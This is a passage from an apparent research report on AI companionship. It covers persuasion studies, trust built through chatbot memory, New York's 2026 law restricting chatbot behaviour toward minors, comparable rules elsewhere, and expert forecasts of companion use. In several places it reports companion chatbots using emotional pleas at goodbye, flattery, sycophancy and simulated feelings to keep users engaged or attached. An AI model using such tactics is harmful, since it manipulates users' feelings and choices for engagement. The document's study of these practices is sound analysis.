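The larger study deserves more weight on the average effect of personal data on political opinions. It tested many more people, models and issues, so a fluke with one model or topic would hardly affect its result. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now beats expert human persuaders. But that advantage could come from speed, facts or tailoring, and the result alone does not show which.

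Neither Salvi and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues tested arguments personalised with the kind of information that a memory feature collects over months. Age and party affiliation are crude clues to what persuades someone. A note that the learner driver fears failure, lives alone and trusts the chatbot's advice about roundabouts could be far more useful to a persuader, at least for personal decisions.

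### Familiarity and trust

Personal knowledge may also work more slowly, by making people trust the chatbot before it tries to persuade them of anything. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who used general-purpose AI for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, participants wrote a diary entry after each such conversation, and the researchers then interviewed them. The study produced 92 diary entries and 75 chat transcripts.

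Participants came to trust the chatbot partly because personalisation made it feel familiar, but also because they understood how such systems work and felt in control of the conversation. The chatbots' language was consistently personal, positive and persuasive. Volpato and colleagues suggest that this encouraged trust but also made it harder for participants to remember that they were talking to a machine trained to converse.

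Chen and Hiniker's participants describe something similar. One thought her companion really cared because it brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier. Another felt closer to hers as it learned more about her, until it seemed "more than a tool".

These accounts seem to conflict with the four-week steering trial, in which access to earlier chats barely changed how people felt about a chatbot. The trial assigned this access at random, so it is better evidence about cause. But its participants had only short conversations with a chatbot the researchers had chosen, while the diary writers already relied on theirs. Eight of the 32 people who started the diary study did not finish it, and anyone who had tried AI for support and come to distrust it would not have qualified. The diary study therefore can't show how often personalisation produces trust, although it can describe how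 trust feels to people who have it.

More trust does not necessarily mean more influence either. In the *Science* experiments on sycophancy, participants trusted advice less when they knew it came from AI, but the advice changed their judgement just as much. To show that familiarity makes people easier to influence, researchers would have to vary what a chatbot remembers and measure whether users follow its advice, including bad advice.

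### Pressure or personal data?

The evidence that emotional pressure works is stronger than the evidence that using personal data does. De Freitas and colleagues found the emotional tactics in five commercial apps, assigned them to participants at random, and measured what people did as well as what they said. All five tactics they tested worked, and the most effective one worked again in a second experiment. A small study of personal data found a large but uncertain benefit, while a much larger study found very little benefit.

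This comparison is limited because the experiments measured different things. Staying in a chat for another minute is a small concession, and a political opinion may be harder to shift. The goodbye experiments also do not show that people returned more often, lost sleep or became dependent. An extra 82 seconds matters little once but could matter more if it happened every night. No experiment has followed people for long enough to find out.

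The two routes may also reinforce each other. De Freitas argues that a companion that acts hurt when a user leaves appeals to the user's wish to look after others as well as their own need for comfort. De Freitas therefore predicts that the same plea will keep people in the conversation longer once personalisation, repeated conversations or shared confidences have made them more attached. Researchers could test this by assigning people to companions with or without memory for several weeks, then varying the reply to their goodbye.

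## New York's 2026 law on chatbots and children

On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on how chatbots may talk to people under 18. Earlier American laws mostly require companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human and to respond properly when a user mentions suicide. New York's law restricts personalisation and emotional attunement, including simulated emotion, flattery and using what a child has confided. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

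### Whom the law covers

The law's title refers to "artificial intelligence companions", but it covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as companion apps such as Replika. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that takes ordinary written or spoken language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts systems that businesses use internally. It also exempts customer service bots and tools for research or technical help, but only if they cannot respond on other topics.

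Companies must withhold the restricted features from every user in New York until they establish that the user is an adult, so an adult who declines to prove their age gets the children's version. A company may accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. Until the state issues detailed rules, companies must offer more than one reasonable way to check age. At least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the information collected for an age check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it.

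The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek court orders, damages and up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of any algorithm trained on it. Families cannot sue under the final text, although an earlier version would have let them.

### What chatbots may not do

The law lists 12 "unsafe" features. Several concern dangerous content, such as promoting self-harm, producing sexual material or encouraging a child to keep the conversations secret. Others concern the ordinary manner of a chatbot. With a user under 18, it may not:

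- suggest that it is human, is alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- present anything as its personal opinion, or make emotional appeals
- engage in flattery or sycophancy
- raise the user's emotions beyond responding directly to what the user wrote
- use information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that the user gave more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session

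The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship to the list. The last restriction in the list covers only the use of sensitive information about a minor's health, so a company could apparently keep that information. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, however, quotes Hochul as saying that chatbots will no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health.

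### Three replies

The law clearly covers a companion chatbot that tells a 15-year-old going to bed, "I'll be lonely without you." The reply claims a human emotion, makes an emotional appeal and probably implies a personal relationship. Calling the companion a fictional character would not exempt it, because the law explicitly covers fictional characters. Read literally, the law's wording would also stop a chatbot from playing Juliet for a pupil rehearsing a school play.

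The restriction also clearly covers an assistant asking, "Did you make up with Maya after yesterday's quarrel?" if the user mentioned the quarrel in an earlier session or more than 12 hours earlier, because a quarrel with a friend is a personal matter. If the user described it at 11 p.m. and continued the same session at 8 a.m., the assistant could still refer to it, though an unprompted question about how the user feels would break a different rule. The law makes no exception for a teenager who wants the assistant to remember.

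The law also makes no exception for safety. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, a message they send on Wednesday might be alarming only to a reader who knows that. The assistant would need Monday's conversation to recognise the danger, and the law appears to forbid using it.

It is unclear whether the law applies to a homework helper that says "Well done" after a pupil solves an equation. The law does not define flattery or sycophancy, and under the definition used in this report, praise for a correct answer is neither. The same words after a wrong answer would be sycophantic. "I think you've done brilliantly" is riskier because it also sounds like a personal opinion. A helper that can discuss only algebra might be exempt as a research or technical tool, but a general assistant would not be.

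The doubts apply to much of what makes a reply considerate. If the learner driver were 17, "In May it was roundabouts" could count as using an old personal matter. "I'm sorry, that's a miserable result" responds directly to the user's feelings, which the law permits, but a strict reader could say that "I'm sorry" suggests the chatbot has emotions.

### From disclosure to behaviour

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, shows the older approach. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), it requires companies to have protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts, tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks and prevent sexually explicit material. New York's 2025 law, which remains in force alongside the new one, requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the companion is not human. Laws in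 Oregon and Washington take effect on the same day as New York's new one. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes the Oregon and Washington laws as focused on suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation, though for minors they also restrict some manipulative tactics, such as messages that simulate abandonment.

California's law has since moved closer to New York's. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take "reasonable measures" to stop a companion chatbot from claiming emotions or a special understanding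 of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or giving disproportionate praise. By default, a child can use a company's companion chatbots for only two hours a day, and only a parent can change this limit.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's specific duties towards known minors. The deletion is not delayed, but most of the new duties begin only in July 2027, so California's children may have less protection in the first half of that year.

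### The European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban protects people of all ages from subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort their behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with a similar harm test, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age. A companion chatbot's plea that keeps a teenager chatting for another minute would probably not meet that test, but the plea alone would violate New York's law.

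China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that simulate a personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction, but not work assistants, learning tools or question-answering services. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. Providers may not encourage emotional dependency in users of any age by "excessively catering" to them. They must also assess a service's safety before launch and report to the authorities. The maximum fine is only about $30,000, but the authorities can suspend a service.

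| | New York | California (SB 1119) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated emotion or relationships | Banned for minors | Reasonable measures to prevent claims of emotion and simulated romance with minors | No virtual partners or relatives for minors |
| Flattery | Banned for minors | Reasonable measures against disproportionate praise of minors | No excessive catering, at any age |
| Memory | No use of personal matters from earlier sessions or after 12 hours | Off by default, with some leeway from age 16 | Users can copy and delete their chat history |
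| Ending a chat | No specific rule | Reasonable measures against discouraging breaks | Provider must not obstruct a user's exit |
| Takes effect | January 2027 | Mostly July 2027 | July 2026 |

China's experience shows how companies may react to broad wording. Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, shut down user-made characters around the deadline, with about ten days' notice. Just Security reports that some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. Smaller apps kept running, so users who moved to them may have had less protection.

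### The case for the law

Supporters of the law point first to how many children use these products. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Common Sense Media is not a neutral source, because it helped to draft the law. However, a study by the research organisation RAND also found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

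The stronger argument for a law is that it binds competitors too. Users often reward flattery and stay longer when a companion pleads with them, so a company that gives up both on its own may lose business to one that doesn't. Companies can also change their own rules at any time. OpenAI already instructs its models not to tell people what they want to hear, but nobody outside the company can enforce that. Disclosure alone would not have the same effect as a law against these practices, because most users already know they are talking to a machine.

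### Objections

Critics argue that the law will deprive young people of useful help. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, warned in a memo about an earlier version, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), that minors would lose access to educational technology. Newsom had a similar worry in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a Californian bill that he thought might effectively ban minors from using such chatbots. New York's law does not ban children from using chatbots, but a company may decide that excluding them is safer than trying to comply. Just Security reports that 91.7% of young Americans who had used chatbots for mental health advice found it helpful. This suggests that many would miss the advice, though it doesn't show that the advice did them good.

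The law also applies the same rules to 17-year-olds and seven-year-olds. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked legislators to cover only children under 13, arguing that older teenagers use the internet very differently. That would leave out most of the teenagers whose deaths prompted these laws. California's special provision for memory from age 16 onwards is a more reasonable compromise.

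Age checks require adults to give up some information or accept a restricted chatbot. The rules on anonymity and deletion reduce the risk to privacy. However, a company can satisfy them with a single method that does not require government identification, such as a face scan, which some people would find at least as intrusive.

The most practical objection is that the law's terms are vague. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, says in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The vagueness matters more because no developer can promise that a language model will never flatter anyone. Suppose a chatbot sends young New Yorkers a million replies a day and one in 10,000 is flattering. If each flattering reply counted as a violation,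 the company would face penalties of up to $2.5 million a day. A court might instead treat the chatbot's design as the violation, since the law defines unsafe features as "design features". California avoids much of this problem by requiring reasonable measures instead of perfect results. New York's attorney general could reduce the problem by publishing examples of permitted replies.

The law may be most vulnerable to a challenge on free speech grounds. The Business Council's memo raised constitutional concerns, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of a case against Character.AI. But minors have free speech rights, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling them violent video games. New York can defend its rule on simulated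 emotion as a rule against deceiving customers, but it will find it harder to defend a ban on anything framed as a chatbot's opinion, because that would cover even a view on a novel.

Companies also complain about conflicting state rules. LaCasse reports that 12 states had passed laws on consumer chatbots by July 2026. Though inconvenient, most of the differences are manageable because a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere. Teenagers in other states would then lose features that their own legislators chose to allow. California, for instance, lets parents turn memory on, but New York does not. A federal law could resolve the conflicts, but Congress has done little, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

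### Which restrictions have evidence behind them

The ban on emotional appeals has the best support, since the goodbye experiments found that such appeals keep people talking. But the law may not cover the tactic that worked best, a message such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", because it contains no claim of emotion or relationship, no opinion and no flattery. China's rule against obstructing a user's exit fits that tactic much better.

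Evidence also supports the ban on sycophancy, since flattering advice made adults less willing to repair a quarrel. That finding supports restricting undeserved approval, but not restricting praise for a correct equation, so California's wording matches the evidence more closely than New York's.

The evidence on simulated emotion and friendship is mixed. In the four-week steering trial, friendlier chatbots increased attachment but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The restriction therefore targets attachment, which may or may not lead to harm. Users lose little from it, though, because a chatbot can be kind without claiming to be lonely, and honesty is reason enough to forbid that claim.

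Of the law's rules, the memory rule has the least evidence behind it. Access to earlier chats barely affected attachment in the same trial. Memory profiles can make models more sycophantic, but better notes and instructions reduce that problem without erasing the assistant's record of a child's troubles. Privacy is a better reason for the rule, but a rule meant to protect privacy would limit what companies store as well as what their chatbots mention. Exceptions for safety and for memories that a teenager asks the assistant to use would remove the rule's worst drawbacks. The ban on unprompted questions about feelings is also untested, since no trial described here varied whether the chatbot or the user raised the subject.

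Nearly all this evidence comes from adults. Children may be more susceptible, which is a reason for caution, but nobody has measured by how much. The law could help to fill this gap, because from January the same chatbot should treat 17-year-old New Yorkers differently from 18-year-olds who have proved their age. Researchers could compare the two groups before and after the law takes effect to learn whether the restrictions change how lonely or attached young people become.

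## Researchers' forecasts of AI companionship

The most detailed forecasts of AI companionship concern adults and come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that collects and scores predictions, has surveyed regularly since June 2025. The panel has 339 experts, of whom 119 work on AI policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

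In the third survey, the experts forecast what share of US adults would "self-report using AI for companionship at least once daily" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. As a starting point, the Institute gave them a July 2025 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. In that poll, 6% of US adults said they used AI for companionship daily and 16% said they had done so at least once.

Each expert gave a median, which they thought the result was equally likely to be above or below, and a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the result.

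| End of | Median expert's forecast | Middle half of experts' forecasts | Typical expert's 50% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8–15% | 7–15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 11–25% | 10–25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 16–40% | 15–45% |

A tenth of the experts expected the share to pass 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers, while the median member of the public expected only 20%.

The median forecasts rise at an almost constant rate from 6% in mid-2025, by about 1.6 percentage points a year until the end of 2027, 1.7 until 2030 and 1.5 until 2040. Consumer technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. Some experts may have expected that pattern, but a median of many different forecasts can hide it.

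### Reasons for high and low forecasts

Many researchers who gave high forecasts started from loneliness, citing an estimate that it affects about half of American adults. One of them compared AI companions with Facebook, which about half of adults used daily in 2021. A researcher who gave a low forecast compared AI companions with therapy, used by about a quarter of adults, and took that share as the likely upper limit.

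Neither Facebook nor therapy is a close comparison for AI companionship. People joined Facebook partly because their friends were already there, which isn't a reason to use a chatbot. Therapy costs money and requires appointments, so the number of patients understates how many people would like a free conversation at any hour. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the "quarter" comes from a study that counted people who only took medication.

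Researchers who gave high forecasts expected chatbots to become more emotionally skilled and companies to build them into phones, cars and glasses, so that even people who hadn't sought a companion would end up with one. This resembles the argument that users who start with practical tasks slide into emotional reliance. Those who gave low forecasts thought most people would find such company unfulfilling or embarrassing, and that the novelty would wear off.

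Both sides expected young people to use AI companions more, but disagreed about whether the rest of the population would too. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), young adults use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do. Yet in a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt people who use them as support for loneliness. This weakens the case for rapid growth only a little, because people can keep using chatbots this way even if they disapprove of it.

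Forecasters who gave high estimates often thought regulation was unlikely, but New York and California have since introduced it. This may have little direct effect on the forecast, because the panel's question counts only adults. However, a child who is eight in 2027 will be 21 in 2040, and may have grown up with chatbots that were not allowed to claim to be a friend.

### From 4% to 27%

Estimates of how many Americans already use AI for emotional support or companionship vary widely across surveys from 2026. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Because these groups can overlap, between 10% and 14% do at least one of the two. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey, which covered 5,119 adults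 in February.

Pew's figure for any use of AI for companionship (4%) is lower than AP-NORC's figure for daily use (6%), even though any use includes daily use. The polls' wording is a more likely explanation than a fall in use during the seven months between them. Pew listed "emotional support or advice" separately, so people who confide in a chatbot could choose that and not "companionship". AP-NORC let people decide what companionship meant.

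An Elon University poll, for which Washington Post journalists helped to write the questions, produced a much higher figure. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classifies 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". People qualified if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, which included entertainment. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes the interactions of all these people as "significant", although using a chatbot once for entertainment could have been enough to qualify.

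Multiplying each purpose's share by 27% shows how common it was among all online adults.

| Purpose in the past six months | Share of "companion users" | Share of online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Companionship when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Role-play | 17% | 5% |
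| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

The two surveys nearly agree on their most comparable items. In the Elon poll, about 10% of online adults had asked for personal advice and 5% had sought company when lonely, compared with 10% and 4% in Pew's. Most of the gap between 4% and 27% therefore comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

The same people answered differently depending on how the questions were worded. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), which gives the poll's full results, reports that 17% of the companion users described AI as "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when they could also choose "mostly a tool" with some friendly conversations. When asked simply whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes. Similarly, 20% selected companionship when lonely from a list of uses, but 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone".

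EMARKETER's *Study shows Gen Z relies on AI for work* reports that 23% of Americans aged 18 to 28 in a Gallup study had used AI as a friend. A larger Gallup study, which 404 Media reported in November 2026, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone else had used AI as a companion, roughly 26 of every 33 people who did so would still have had a close friend.

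CIP's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports the highest figure, with 42.8% of about 1,058 people using AI at least weekly for emotional support or personal issues. The full sample covered 70 countries, with an average of 15 people in each, so the result is a poor guide to any one country.

### How to tell whether the panel was right

The Institute's scoring rules use a broader definition than the forecast question. Nationally representative polls qualify if they measure daily use of AI for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". If several polls from the preceding 12 months qualify, the Institute will normally use the most recent reliable one. If none do, it will survey at least 1,000 adults itself about daily use "for companionship", the question's narrower wording.

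Suppose the learner driver asks a chatbot for a calming word every night. The scoring rules count this, as emotional support, but the learner might answer no to a survey that mentions only companionship. If millions of people are in the same position, the forecast could turn out right or wrong depending on which organisation publishes a poll that year.

Neither Pew nor Elon measured how often people use AI for companionship, so their surveys can't show whether AP-NORC's 6% has risen, but they do suggest upper limits. With Pew's wording, only 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship at all, so daily use can't exceed that. In the Elon poll, 36% of companion users used chatbots daily for any purpose, so daily use for the seven companion purposes can't exceed about 10% of online adults (27% × 36%). The forecast of 10% for the end of 2027 might already be nearly true on Elon's broader definition,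 but on Pew's, use would have to more than double. The fairest test would be to repeat AP-NORC's question word for word, because the experts' starting figure came from it.

The forecast for 2040 is bold, however companionship is defined. Gottfried and colleagues found that 24% of US adults now use chatbots daily for any purpose, including work and searching for information. The median expert expects a larger share to use AI daily for companionship alone.

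In *What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI*, MaxR (2021) asked forecasters on the site Metaculus to predict how many customers the most popular romantic chatbot would reach by the end of 2024. Their combined estimate was 5.84 million. In February 2025 the site closed the question as "Ambiguous", so the forecasts could not be scored.

### What the panel has said since

The Institute's summaries of its eighth and tenth surveys cover related questions but give no new figures for companionship, so the 2025 forecasts remain the latest. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 68.4% of experts surveyed in April and May expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. So did 66.7% of the public, but only 50.9% of superforecasters. Most experts also expected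 AI to make people better at solving problems, so their pessimism about relationships does not reflect a general pessimism about AI.

Experts had also raised their estimates of AI's overall impact on society since 2025. This might lead them to expect more AI companionship, though AI could transform medicine and industry without many people forming friendships with it.

For the tenth survey, in June and July, forecasters predicted how satisfied people would be with their lives. The Gallup World Poll measures this on a ladder from 0 to 10, and the global average was 5.44 in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that most groups' median forecasts rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, even if AI advances rapidly. Forecasters noted that the average barely moved during the 2008 financial crisis or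 the COVID-19 pandemic. Some also expected the wealth from AI to be shared unequally, or expected people to lose their sense of purpose.

This forecast is nearly useless for judging whether companions will make their users happier, because even a large benefit or harm to users would be too small to show up in a rounded global average. If 30% of American adults used one and each gained a full point on the ladder, the global average would rise by about 0.012 points (0.3 × 1 × 0.04), since Americans are about 4% of the world's population.

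The panel's record on AI capabilities suggests that its forecasts tend to be too low. In the eighth survey, the median expert expected that the best model at the end of 2026 would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that in the Institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. But companionship depends on what people want as well as what models can do, so forecasts about it are less certain to be too low.

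### Altman on persuasion

Some of the best-known forecasts about emotionally skilled AI concern the technology itself and don't include probabilities. In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that AI would probably be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes.

The first part of the forecast is testable and has largely come true, at least in writing, since AI now beats expert human persuaders in text-based dialogue. This doesn't show that AI can out-persuade a trusted friend or a skilled speaker in person.

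Altman also predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, which nobody can check until the second happens. The panel's eighth survey used a somewhat lower bar, a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much. Experts gave such a system an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. On that timetable, persuasion would have come first by more than two decades. If the system arrived in 2028, "well before" would be an exaggeration. Altman's warning about strange outcomes is too vague to refute.

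### Suleyman on AI that seems conscious

In his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned of "seemingly conscious AI". He used the term for systems that show the outward signs of consciousness, such as a stable personality, long memory and claims of subjective experience, whether or not they are conscious. Suleyman thought developers could build such a system with existing technology and technology that would mature within two or three years. He expected that many people would then be convinced enough of its consciousness to campaign for AI rights.

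Part of Suleyman's forecast can be tested because it has a date, but its window runs until 2027 or 2028. Some of the features it describes are already common. Chatbots have long memories, and models released between 2023 and 2025 increasingly presented themselves as social partners. Public belief that AI is conscious has changed less. In the four-week steering trial, a friendlier chatbot made people slightly more likely to think AI is conscious, but most still doubted it. In the Elon poll, 36% of companion users, or about 10% of online adults, agreed that AI "cares about my well-being", though some may have meant only that it gives considerate advice. The campaign to bring back GPT-4o has based its appeal at least partly on its users' loss rather than on AI rights.

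Suleyman mainly wanted to persuade companies not to build such systems. If his warning succeeded, his prediction would not come true. Because a forecast of people's behaviour can change that behaviour, a warning that doesn't come true is weak evidence that its author was wrong.

### Experts on being human in 2035

Elon University's *Being Human in 2035*, published in April 2025, collected the views of about 300 technology experts on how AI would change people within a decade. More of them expected harm than benefit for nine of 12 human traits, including empathy, mental well-being, and social and emotional intelligence. They were more hopeful about curiosity, decision-making and creativity. The experts were not a random sample, so the results describe only those who answered.

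The Institute's panel has since been similarly pessimistic about relationships, but the fact that two groups of experts agree doesn't show that either is right. The month-long trials described earlier had mixed results on loneliness and social health, and none measured anything like a decline in empathy across a society.

The prediction has a date but no agreed measure. A testable version could be that American students' average score on an established empathy questionnaire will fall by at least 0.1 standard deviations between 2025 and 2035. Researchers would still need other evidence to tell whether AI had caused any fall.
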